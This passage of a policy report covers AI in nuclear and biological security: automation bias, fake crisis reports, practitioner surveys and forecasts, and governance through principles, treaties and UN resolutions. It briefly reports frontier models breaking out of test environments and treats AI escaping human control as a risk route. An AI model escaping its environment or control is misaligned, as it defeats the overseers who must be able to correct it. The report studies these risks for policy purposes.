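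Newer models have replaced all three and may behave differently. A government that wanted to use a model in a crisis would need to test that model with many descriptions of the same events. It should also give experienced officials the same descriptions, since their advice may change with the wording too.

### Do people trust machines too much?

Bad AI advice can lead to bad human decisions through automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much. In an experiment that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting, with help from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

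If the same is true of officers, a short introductory course on AI could make them worse at spotting mistakes made by AI. But the participants were ordinary adults who faced no consequences for a wrong answer, and trained officers might be more careful or more complacent than they were.

Real accidents provide better evidence about soldiers under pressure. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence system mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. Less than two weeks later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. In both cases, people failed to correct the software's initial mistake.

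People can also make mistakes by ignoring correct information from a machine. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The ship might not have fired if its crew had trusted the computer more.

None of these cases involved nuclear weapons, and a leader considering a nuclear launch would have more advisers and far more to lose than a Patriot crew. A better test would put missile warning officers through realistic exercises in which the AI is usually right but occasionally makes a serious mistake. Researchers could measure how often the officers catch these mistakes and whether they also start to reject correct warnings.

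### False reports of attacks, accidents and outbreaks

Leaders also get information from television and social media. In December 2016, a fake news story claimed that an Israeli minister had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded by publicly reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel replied that the story was false, and the exchange ended there.

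The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 produced more dangerous rumours. Social media posts claimed that an Indian strike had caused a radiation leak at Kirana Hills, a Pakistani military area with past links to nuclear weapons work. The IAEA said it knew of no leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan. Soon afterwards, Pakistan's foreign minister told parliament that a British newspaper had praised his country's air force, but he was quoting a fake front page.

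Similar fakes have appeared in the war in Ukraine. In June 2023, hackers broadcast a fake address by Putin on radio stations in Russian border regions. The fake Putin said that Ukraine had invaded and that he was declaring martial law. The Kremlin quickly denied it.

AI makes fakes cheaper to produce and more convincing, and Singer notes that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and shared them online. But people made effective fakes before AI, and no public evidence shows that any of these incidents changed a country's nuclear alert level. Governments can check a reported nuclear explosion against seismic and satellite data within minutes. A false report is more dangerous when it matches what a government already fears, or when a real attack has damaged the sensors that could disprove it.

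Biological rumours may last longer because they are harder to check. In February 2020, a fake email in the name of Ukraine's health ministry claimed that the country had five cases of coronavirus, but Ukraine had not yet confirmed any. That day, protesters in the town of Novi Sanzhary threw stones at buses carrying people evacuated from China.

The email caused a local riot, but a false report of a biological attack during a war could have much worse effects. Early symptoms often resemble those of common diseases, and laboratories may need days to identify an unusual organism. During those days, forged hospital records or AI-generated videos of sick soldiers could look like evidence of an attack. A government might accuse its rival, or give its troops protective equipment, which the rival might interpret as a sign that the government is preparing its own attack.

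Convincing fakes also make real evidence easier to deny. A state that had caused an outbreak could dismiss genuine hospital footage as AI-generated. This could make other governments less willing to believe a true warning.

### How AI could help

AI could make false alarms rarer by comparing data from several sensors and recognising harmless events, such as reflected sunlight. Whether this makes war less likely depends on how people respond to the alarms that remain. Suppose a warning system produces ten false alarms in a decade and officers mistake 1 per cent of them for real attacks. If AI cuts the number to two, the risk falls as long as officers mistake less than 5 per cent of those for real attacks. If they come to trust the system so much that they exceed that rate, the risk rises.

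A designer can also reduce false alarms by making the system less sensitive, but then it may miss a real attack. A country that trusts its ability to retaliate can accept that risk more easily.

Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think. If software checked a warning five minutes faster, a president could use that time to consult another adviser or wait for radar data. But the military might use it to prepare a launch sooner. To keep the extra time for leaders to think, governments would need to write it into their procedures and practice using it that way in exercises.

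AI may be most useful before a crisis begins. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI's most important effect will be to help people think differently about escalation, risk and bargaining. Payne suggests that models could play thousands of simulated crises and reveal possibilities that planners had missed. This seems a sensible use even for imperfect models, because officials have time to question a strange result. It would be risky to treat the results as predictions of what a particular opponent would do.

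AI could help leaders communicate in a crisis by quickly translating messages and pointing out changes from what the other side said earlier. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode a long settlement offer from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. Modern communication links have removed most of that delay, so AI would mainly help leaders understand the message. Human translators should still check any phrase that could be read as either a threat or an offer.

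AI can also help detect fake videos, although forgers can use the same tools to make better fakes. Officials can use a direct line between governments to ask whether a speech is genuine. If the other government answers honestly, this could expose even a fake that no software can detect.

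## How practitioners assess these risks

No AI-assisted nuclear or biological catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate the likelihood of one from past cases. Governments rely heavily on specialists' opinions when deciding which dangers deserve money and attention. Researchers have collected these opinions through surveys, interviews and forecasting studies. The answers are informative about several disputed questions, but they can't show whether most of the risk lies between extinction and lone-actor misuse, because researchers have mostly asked about other things.

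### Why judgement replaces data

One specialist might put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent and another at 1.5 per cent. About 250 years would have to pass without such an epidemic before the evidence favoured the lower figure by 20 to 1.

Much of the other evidence is secret, because governments classify what they know about rivals' weapons programmes and about their own warning systems. Practitioners with security clearances may have seen some of this material, which is a good reason to ask them, but they can report only their conclusions. A reader therefore can't tell whether a worried answer is based on classified material or on the news.

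AI changes faster than researchers can study it. Bajema and Zarka found few historical cases or reliable datasets on AI in weapons programmes, and considered much of the published literature speculative. They therefore consulted specialists, deliberately favouring those who advise or support government decision-makers.

### The 2026 survey of US practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, surveyed national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026, with funding from the Future of Life Institute. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. The survey was completed by 111 people, 16 of them in an interview, and IST offered each $150. Most respondents (87 per cent) had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years.

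Respondents ranked the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security. Adversarial misuse was in the top three for 72 per cent of them, and automated disinformation for 51 per cent. Weaknesses in the security of AI systems and humans gradually giving up control to AI were each in the top three for 39 per cent.

Asked separately about military uses of AI, 62 per cent of respondents put AI speeding up decisions beyond human command among their top three concerns. This is much closer to a structural risk than to misuse, because it could happen to a military with only good intentions.

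In the survey, 26 per cent of respondents estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. A majority estimated less than a 1 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. Many respondents therefore took seriously the possibility of a disaster that humanity survives, but the catastrophe question did not specify who or what, beyond AI, would cause it.

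The survey's median respondent gave a 33 per cent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), instead presents 33 per cent as the share of respondents who expected this to happen. IST also reports that 61 per cent considered the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept. That is 34 of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both underlying questions. These 34 people make up 31 per cent of the full sample.

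More than a third of respondents were "extremely concerned" about the lack of international norms for military AI, but none gave that rating to any other diplomatic risk on the list. This difference is surprising enough to suggest a fault in the questionnaire.

### What the specialists answered

Respondents could also answer questions about their own fields, and 42 took the section on cybersecurity and infrastructure. Of these, 88 per cent expected AI to significantly improve or transform defence, but 57 per cent expected AI to favour attackers in the near term. About 70 per cent listed attacks that move faster than defenders can respond among their top three challenges, and 68 per cent listed a lower barrier to entry for less-skilled attackers.

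The same group was most worried about AI that finds software flaws and turns them into working attacks. Just over half called this a critical risk, and 90 per cent called it critical or high. Only 23 per cent called new attack techniques a critical risk. In written answers, respondents said small operators of water, rural power and municipal systems were the most exposed targets. These answers fit the attacks on water and energy systems in 2026, in which AI mainly helped with familiar techniques.

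Nobody in this group was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its intended limits in cyberspace. About half thought regaining control would depend entirely on how the operators had built the system. Several incidents in which frontier models broke out of their test environments became public only after the survey closed, so these answers may already be too optimistic.

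The nuclear section also had 42 respondents, mostly specialists in defence or in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Half were concerned about putting AI into NC3, 21 per cent were positive and the rest were neutral or had mixed views. The two most common fears were wrong or ambiguous AI recommendations and automation bias under time pressure. Each was among the top three fears of 62 per cent of respondents, and 52 per cent included the difficulty of understanding how a system reached its conclusion.

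The written answers were similar. Respondents feared accidental nuclear use more than a deliberate attack, and some worried that a weaker nuclear power would build an automated launch system like Perimeter and that it would malfunction. They trusted AI with some protective tasks but not with command authority. They thought its clearest benefit would be verifying limits on nuclear weapons.

In the nuclear group, 72 per cent wanted confidence-building measures for AI, such as exchanging information about its role in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and 62 per cent wanted to prohibit specific uses of AI. Among all respondents, 96 per cent said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons.

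These nuclear results mainly concern existing arsenals, so they provide little evidence about whether AI helps a state build its first weapon or helps an intruder attack a reactor.

Only 25 people answered the questions on chemical and biological weapons, so each person accounts for four percentage points. About half thought AI favours attackers, 24 per cent saw a rough balance and 12 per cent thought it favours defenders. Sixty-four per cent were very or extremely concerned about biological research that could serve both peaceful and harmful purposes, compared with 41 per cent for chemical research.

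A third of this group thought AI had already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons development, and another 37 per cent expected it to do so within two or three years. For defence, they most favoured using AI to detect outbreaks early. In written answers they disagreed about whether the main threat was small non-state groups or state programmes, the distinction that matters most for intermediate risks.

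### A year of expert elicitation

With funding from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Bajema and Zarka spent a year reviewing the literature, interviewing specialists, running a survey of about 150 questions and holding a workshop. They asked about the next five to ten years and covered each weapon's path from research to delivery.

They give no overall number of respondents, and they describe the ratings in words such as "most" and "majority", without publishing scores:

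| Stage | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Most saw AI as useful for simulation and modelling, given good data | A majority saw AI as useful, given good data |
| Acquisition | No survey rating published | Some help, limited by supplier checks and the need for skill |
| Production | Incremental help, with doubts about the most sensitive parts | Major help with scaling up, especially for well-resourced programmes |
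| Planning and delivery | No survey rating published | Agreement that AI can help, depending on the data |
| Disinformation | No survey rating published | Overwhelming agreement that AI could make an attack's effects worse |

Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI's effect on these weapons has so far been incremental rather than revolutionary. They call AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser" and expect the greatest risks to come from actors who already have expertise and resources. Of the practitioner studies, theirs most directly supports the view that capable actors pose a greater risk than novices.

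The report is inconsistent about where AI helps most. The main text points to early research and design, while the survey summary lists planning, operational support and disinformation as the areas of greatest near-term impact. Perhaps AI could in principle help more with design but will help with disinformation sooner, though nobody outside the project can check this without the survey scores.

### Interviews by the Nuclear Threat Initiative

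The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) held 30 structured interviews with experts in nuclear security and emerging technology for *The Convergence of AI and Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Security*. Interviewers asked which risks from AI and other new technologies could lead to the use of nuclear weapons, how the same technologies might help prevent it, and who should pay for and govern the necessary measures.

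*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws on expert interviews to examine both risks and opportunities. FutureSafe, the emerging technology programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), published it in November 2025. According to NTI, the work grew out of discussions among its scientific advisers, who were concerned that rapid commercial innovation could undermine a nuclear modernisation plan focused on replacing Cold War arsenals.

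NTI uses "nuclear security" in an unusually broad sense here. Its questions cover preventing the use of nuclear weapons as well as protecting nuclear materials and plants.

Thirty interviews can reveal mechanisms that a survey's designers never thought to list, but they are too few to show how common each view is. The questions also prompt people to name risks, so a long list is not in itself evidence of great danger. NTI planned to have a group of nuclear practitioners and technologists then evaluate the risks and set priorities. That ranking would be more useful for comparing intermediate risks than the interviews alone.

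### Forecasts of biological and other catastrophes

The figures given by the two imaginary specialists at the start of this section came from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events. Its paper *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test.

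Over ten years, the first figure implies a chance of about 3 per cent and the second about 14 per cent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59 per cent of the experts had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory work. The higher forecast was for 2028, on the assumption that models reached these abilities in early 2026. The institute also found that the experts underestimated the models of the time, so some of the abilities they considered hypothetical may already have existed.

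In August 2025, the organisation Active Site told the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) about its laboratory trial with novices, which Hong and colleagues later published. FRI asked experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, to forecast the trial's results and say how each possible result would change their view of biological risk. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' estimates of that risk moved much closer together once they had seen the results and each other's forecasts.

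The forecasts may have converged because people learned from the evidence or because they didn't want to stand out. FRI showed them both the trial results and the other forecasts, so a control group that saw only the trial results would help to separate the two effects.

An earlier FRI tournament asked about much larger disasters. Between June and October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of catastrophe and extinction. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the superforecasters generally gave lower estimates of biological risk than the specialists did. In the later study of language models, the two groups gave similar answers. The tournament asked separately about state and non-state use of biological weapons, but some published figures combine the two.

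The largest recent study surveyed AI specialists rather than security practitioners. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey, funded by the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over the next five years. The survey used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers.

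The experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophic harm, and competition between developers or states a 16.6 per cent chance. These two risks also had the highest average severity, followed closely by weapons and cyberattacks. Competition, a structural risk, therefore ranked near the top of a list that also included deliberate misuse.

These percentages are very high partly because a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion or comparably severe harm to society. A cyberattack could meet the financial threshold without killing anyone. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 85 per cent or more. But the risks clearly overlap, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, and the same event could count under several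 headings. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as expert belief, not calibrated real-world frequencies.

### How the assessments compare

| Assessment | Who answered | What they judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 US practitioners, April–July 2026 | Threats from AI to US national security | 72% put adversarial misuse in their top three |
| Bajema and Zarka | 20–53 specialists for most nuclear and biological questions; published September 2025 | AI's effect on each stage of a weapons programme | Evolution, with the largest gains for capable actors |
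| Nuclear Threat Initiative | 30 experts; analysis published November 2025 | How new technology could cause or prevent nuclear use | Risks and opportunities for a later group to rank |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | 46 experts and 22 forecasters, before the spring of 2025 | Yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths | 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable models |
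| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Chance and severity of harm from 24 AI risks in five years | At least a 10% chance of catastrophe for 18 of them |

The studies agree most clearly about AI in nuclear forces. Bajema and Zarka warned that using AI for early warning and targeting could make miscalculation more likely, and IST's nuclear respondents most feared bad advice and misplaced trust. None of these problems requires a malicious user. These concerns support the case for studying structural risks, but they do not show how large those risks are.

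Disinformation also appears near the top of three of the lists. The implications for nuclear and biological security are less clear, because respondents may have been thinking of elections or public opinion rather than a faked attack.

The sharpest disagreement is over how much AI would help novices. IST's biological respondents thought the main danger was that AI would lower the barrier for less-skilled actors, while Bajema and Zarka's specialists expected novices to gain little. Improvements in AI models may explain some of the difference, since IST collected its answers at least seven months after Bajema and Zarka's study appeared. Both groups were also small and may have contained different kinds of specialist.

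Most of IST's biological respondents expected AI to increase weapons risk "meaningfully" within three years, while Bajema and Zarka saw no revolution. Both views could be right, because AI could give a state programme a meaningful advantage by saving it a year without changing who can build a weapon.

Righetti estimated a 0.15 per cent yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, and FRI estimated 0.3 per cent for all human-caused epidemics. The two studies used different people, methods and thresholds, so the difference between their figures cannot be taken as the risk from states, skilled groups and accidents. If the same experts had answered both questions, the difference would have been a very useful estimate of that risk.

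### What "adversarial misuse" leaves open

IST described adversarial misuse with the example of AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. A respondent who ranked it first might have been thinking of a Chinese military cyber unit, which is an intermediate risk, or of an aggrieved student using a chatbot, which is lone-actor misuse. Both answers would count towards the 72 per cent.

The survey therefore neither confirms nor refutes the claim by Shaw, Herzog and Potter that most AI-related nuclear and biological risks may lie between extinction and lone-actor misuse. It also doesn't support the opposite claim, that practitioners put lone attackers first. Even if every respondent had been thinking of states, the survey would only have ranked the risks, and a risk can be in everyone's top three without accounting for most of the expected harm.

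The word "adversarial" is also a problem because some dangers would come partly from the respondents' own government. If the United States used AI to track Chinese missile trucks and China responded by putting its forces on higher alert, no adversary would have misused AI. The main ranking had no obvious place for this concern, although when asked separately, 54 per cent of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the two countries and 7 per cent expected it to reduce that risk.

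### Who answered, and who did not

People who worry about AI are more likely to spend 40 minutes answering questions about it, and 93 per cent of IST's respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. About 80 of the 111 respondents put misuse in their top three. If IST had received 350 answers, the share would have been between 23 per cent (if none of the other 239 people had done the same) and 91 per cent (if all of them had). The survey alone can't narrow that range much.

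Selection also affected the specialist sections. Only about 17 respondents listed CBRN weapons among their main areas of expertise, yet 25 answered the chemical and biological questions, so at least eight of those 25 had a different main field. They may still know the subject well, but the press release's label for them, "CBRN experts", is too generous.

All of IST's respondents were based in the United States, and most of Bajema and Zarka's came from there or allied countries. This narrow sampling matters more for nuclear crises than for laboratory skills, because a crisis depends on what both sides believe. American officials can report that they would not use AI to support a disarming strike, but only Chinese or Russian officials know whether they would believe that assurance. Indian and Pakistani practitioners would also know better how their governments respond to false reports.

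### When many experts share the same sources

Practitioners read many of the same reports, attend the same meetings and follow the same news. If one influential briefing is wrong, dozens of them may repeat its mistake. Statisticians can estimate how much this reduces the value of a large sample. If each pair of experts' errors has a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ experts give as much information as this many independent ones:

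$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between the experts' judgments were 0.1, the 111 experts would be equivalent to about nine independent ones. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it is unlikely to be zero. Adding another hundred people from the same circles would hardly raise the effective number.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that their respondents expected human-level AI at about the same time as professional forecasters did, with a median date of 2032. They suggest that different groups are recognising the same leap in capability. They could be right, but the respondents may also have read the forecasts.

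The organisations behind the studies overlap too. The Future of Life Institute funded IST's survey and partnered with the Federation of American Scientists for a roundtable on AI and nuclear risks in February 2026. Two of the survey's four authors work at FRI. The survey's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, also co-wrote the Delphi study, and a number of that study's many co-authors took part in it as experts.

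Bajema works at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, whose researchers argue that capable actors deserve more attention. The James Martin Center also helped found the Vienna Center, which published the elicitation and worked with the Frontier Model Forum on the workshops that Lackner and Kara drew on. These ties are not improper in a small field, but they mean that when several of these studies agree, their findings are not independent confirmations.

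### Why so few forecasts have a score

Weather forecasters learn quickly whether they were right. One common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

$$B=(p-o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. Someone who gives rain a 70 per cent chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

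The Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, is almost useless for judging forecasts of a single rare disaster. In a year without a major epidemic, a forecast of 0.3 per cent scores 0.000009 and one of 1.5 per cent scores 0.000225. Both scores are nearly perfect, although one of the forecasts may be five times too high or too low. For rankings, no event could show that a respondent was wrong to put misuse second.

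Expertise in weapons does not guarantee skill with probabilities either. IST asked for early, middle and late estimates of when human-level AI would arrive and when it would progress to superintelligence. Seventeen respondents gave estimates in an impossible order, and two more gave them exactly backwards. IST handled these answers sensibly. About one in six respondents had trouble with the format, but their judgement about nuclear command could still be excellent.

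### What a better assessment would ask

A better study would ask the same people about every type of risk, using the same number of deaths and the same period. It would also ask for each probability with and without AI, since nuclear war and biological attacks were possible before AI. The table uses invented figures to show how one expert might answer for a disaster that kills at least a million people within ten years.

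| Route to the disaster | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state or skilled group attacks deliberately | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.3 points |
| An unskilled person or group attacks | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 points |
| Governments misjudge a crisis and start a nuclear war | 2.0% | 2.6% | 0.6 points |
| AI escapes human control | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3 points |

The first and third routes, which are the intermediate risks, account for 0.9 of the 1.5 points that AI adds, or 60 per cent. Their share is 83 per cent in the column for the world with AI, because that column includes the risk of nuclear war that exists without AI. This expert would agree that most of the risk is intermediate, but the size of the majority depends on whether the question is about total risk or the risk AI adds. A full comparison would also need to estimate how many people each disaster would kill.

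Researchers could test the effect of wording by giving half the respondents the option "adversarial misuse" and the other half separate options for states, skilled groups and unskilled individuals. They should also vary the order of the options, which IST did not do. If the ranking changed a lot between the two halves, the single 72 per cent figure would be unreliable.

The panel should include practitioners from China, Russia, India and Pakistan, even if they answer anonymously or through a neutral institution. It should also include people who doubt that AI matters much, who are easy to miss when participants invite their friends. Everyone should answer once before any discussion, so that researchers can see how much of the later agreement came from the discussion.

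Finally, every participant should forecast some outcomes that will soon be clear, such as how much time AI will save experienced laboratory teams in a planned trial, or whether a particular nuclear-armed state will publish a policy on AI in early warning by a set date. Dozens of such questions would show which participants give reliable probabilities. Someone who did well could still be wrong about nuclear war, but officials would have a reason to give that person's estimate more weight.

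## Who can restrain these uses of AI, and by what means?

AI companies, individual governments, pairs of rivals and treaty bodies can each restrain some uses of AI in nuclear and biological security. Each tends to expect someone else to act first. Shaw and colleagues complain that many companies and investors don't see restraint on nuclear and biological weapons as their responsibility, and trust governments to regulate tools the companies are still inventing.

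| Who acts | What they can control | What they cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Which models they release, who may use them and for what | Open-weight models after download, competitors with looser terms, governments that run their own models |
| One state | Its own nuclear forces, laboratories, power plants and exports | A rival's forces, or whether the rival believes its assurances |
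| Two rivals | Joint promises, direct lines, warnings about accidents | Third countries, and software that neither will let the other inspect |
| Treaty bodies | Rules and expectations for nearly every country | Members that block consensus, and states that vote no or never join |

Action at one level can make action at another harder. On 16 November 2026, three days before the US and Chinese presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres. Such limits are one of the few ways a government can slow a rival's AI development without the rival's consent. But analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new limits would strain US-China relations.

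### The seven Asilomar principles

The secretariat of the April 2026 Asilomar conference tried to give all these actors a common starting point. Berke and colleagues set out seven principles, which in outline are:

1. AI should strengthen the barriers against using nuclear and biological weapons, and never weaken them.
2. Humans keep meaningful control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and can review and override what AI tells them.
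3. Governments adapt their existing habits of restraint to AI, for example through rules of behaviour and better crisis communication.
4. AI developers assess new capabilities before release and support stronger oversight as the risks grow.
5. Inspectors who use AI keep to established standards of evidence, protect sensitive information and keep their tools out of proliferators' hands.
6. All countries share in AI's benefits, and limits on access go together with efforts to reduce the demand for weapons.
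7. Governments and companies guard against AI-made falsehoods about these weapons and AI-assisted attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

The principles are not binding. Several companies and states have endorsed the need for an Asilomar process, but that is a smaller commitment than endorsing the principles. The principles' wording is also surprisingly close to the extinction-first view. Berke and colleagues call nuclear and biological weapons extinction risks and want companies' legal and financial obligations to prioritize preventing extinction, although most intermediate risks fall well short of extinction.

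### Could anyone audit nuclear decision support?

Under the second principle, civilian and military authorities must be able to audit the data and logic of any AI that supports nuclear decisions, in peacetime and in a crisis.

Auditing the data mostly requires good records, and engineers can already build systems that keep and display them. If a system reports a likely attack, an officer should be able to see which sensors and reports it used, and notice if two of the reports came from the same satellite alert.

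The logic is much harder to audit. An auditor can follow each step of a rules-based system, but nobody can yet do this reliably for a neural network. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that researchers are trying to translate the inner workings of neural networks into concepts people understand, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. A strict reading of the principle would therefore keep today's language models out of nuclear decision support. A looser reading would accept thousands of test cases instead of an explanation, but a system can pass those and still fail on something nobody thought to include, such as the sunlight that fooled the Soviet early-warning system in 1983.

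During a crisis, the most a government could do is show leaders the sources behind each claim and keep someone on duty with the authority to reject the AI's output, because nobody could complete a full audit in ten minutes. Auditors could examine the records afterwards.

These auditors would work for the same state that owns the system. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, has already reviewed the Pentagon's project for a joint command network and recommended a framework to measure its progress. The Pentagon's strategy for the network included linking it to nuclear command, so American civilian auditors have at least a starting point for overseeing such systems. In China, the civilian and military authorities both answer to the Communist Party leadership, so a civilian audit would be less independent.

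A government could check almost nothing about the AI software a rival uses. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how the inspectors did so by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can do this for software, and a government could show inspectors one program and run another the next day. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin expects verification to remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. He puts more hope in governments reducing the risks from their own systems, which they can do without anyone else's agreement.

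### Would a new system lower the risk of nuclear use?

The second principle also permits new surveillance and NC3 systems only when someone has shown that they make nuclear use less likely. Putting the burden of proof on the government that wants the system seems right for something so hard to reverse, but it is much less clear what would count as proof.

A government can't learn from experience whether a new AI system is safe, because nuclear use is so rare that a safe system and a dangerous one could look the same for centuries. It would have to rely on exercises, for example by comparing how often officers act on a false alarm when using the new system and when using the old one.

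The old system has problems too. In an essay for New Paradigms Forum, the former US arms control official Christopher Ford argues that a president facing an attack warning today would have a few minutes to choose from a limited set of prepared options. AI might let the president spare certain targets and see the likely civilian harm from each choice. Ford thinks this could be stabilising, but it could also make nuclear use more likely, because a president may find it easier to order a strike that software has tailored to kill fewer people.

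A government can't establish the overall effect of a surveillance system by testing its own equipment, because that effect depends on how its rival reacts. A satellite network that tracks missile trucks may give its owner better warning of an attack, but it may also lead the country that owns the trucks to put them on higher alert. The two governments would therefore have to discuss the system with each other.

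A strict standard of proof could also keep worse equipment in service. For example, an ageing warning system might have a 1 per cent chance per decade of contributing to a nuclear launch. Engineers might estimate the chance for its replacement at 0.7 per cent, with a range of 0.3 to 1.5. Because that range extends above 1 per cent, they could not prove the replacement safer, and the government would keep the system that is probably more dangerous. It would be better to require strong proof for new functions, such as recommending a response, and less for replacing worn-out parts.

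### Treaties and the United Nations

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026) reports that neither country now has a binding limit. New START did not cover AI, but now that the treaty has expired, either government could respond to a rival's AI surveillance by deploying more warheads without breaking any agreement.

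Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held the first summit of the three countries in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, they agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, and Xi proposed a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis. His proposal could help with misread warnings without requiring anyone to count weapons. But the leaders set no timeline and promised no reductions, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. China still wants the United States and Russia to cut their much larger arsenals first.

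The NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document. Shaw and colleagues report that negotiators had already removed all language about AI from the draft. The conference works by consensus, so one government can block a text that every other member accepts.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to check whether its members comply. In 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, including on compliance and verification, but in December 2024 the group failed to agree on a package of measures. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. AI could help analysts combine clues such as purchases, orders for biological materials and activity at remote laboratories, but somebody would still have to provide that information and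 visit suspicious sites. The convention's next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that commit them to this control and oversight and that rule out systems that independently start a decision to use nuclear weapons.

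The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the resolution in November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that all the nuclear-weapon states voted against it or abstained.

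The United States voted against resolution 80/23 on nuclear command, but its best-known objection is to a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The US delegation feared that the broader resolution would lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control of a critical technology. If the same fear explains the US vote on resolution 80/23, the text gives little reason for that fear. It creates no regulator or inspectors, and governments would report only what their national security allows.

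A stronger objection is that most countries voting yes have no nuclear weapons to control. In October 2026 the disarmament committee passed a Japanese-led resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). The Assembly has approved such a resolution every year for more than three decades, and nine countries still have the weapons. In December, 75 states at a review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for full human control of the weapons, but all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away (ETV Bharat, 2026). Supporters can reply that even a non-binding text gives diplomats a standard to cite whenever a nuclear-armed state announces a new system.

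### What the promises of human control cover

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Other governments have made similar promises, but the wording differs in ways that would matter to someone whose job, like Stanislav Petrov's, is to judge a warning and pass it on.

| Promise | What humans keep | Does it protect the officer who judges a warning? |
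|---|---|---|
| China and the United States, 2024 | Control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Not necessarily |
| France and the United Kingdom | Control and involvement in actions "critical to informing and executing" the decision | Probably, because a warning informs the decision |
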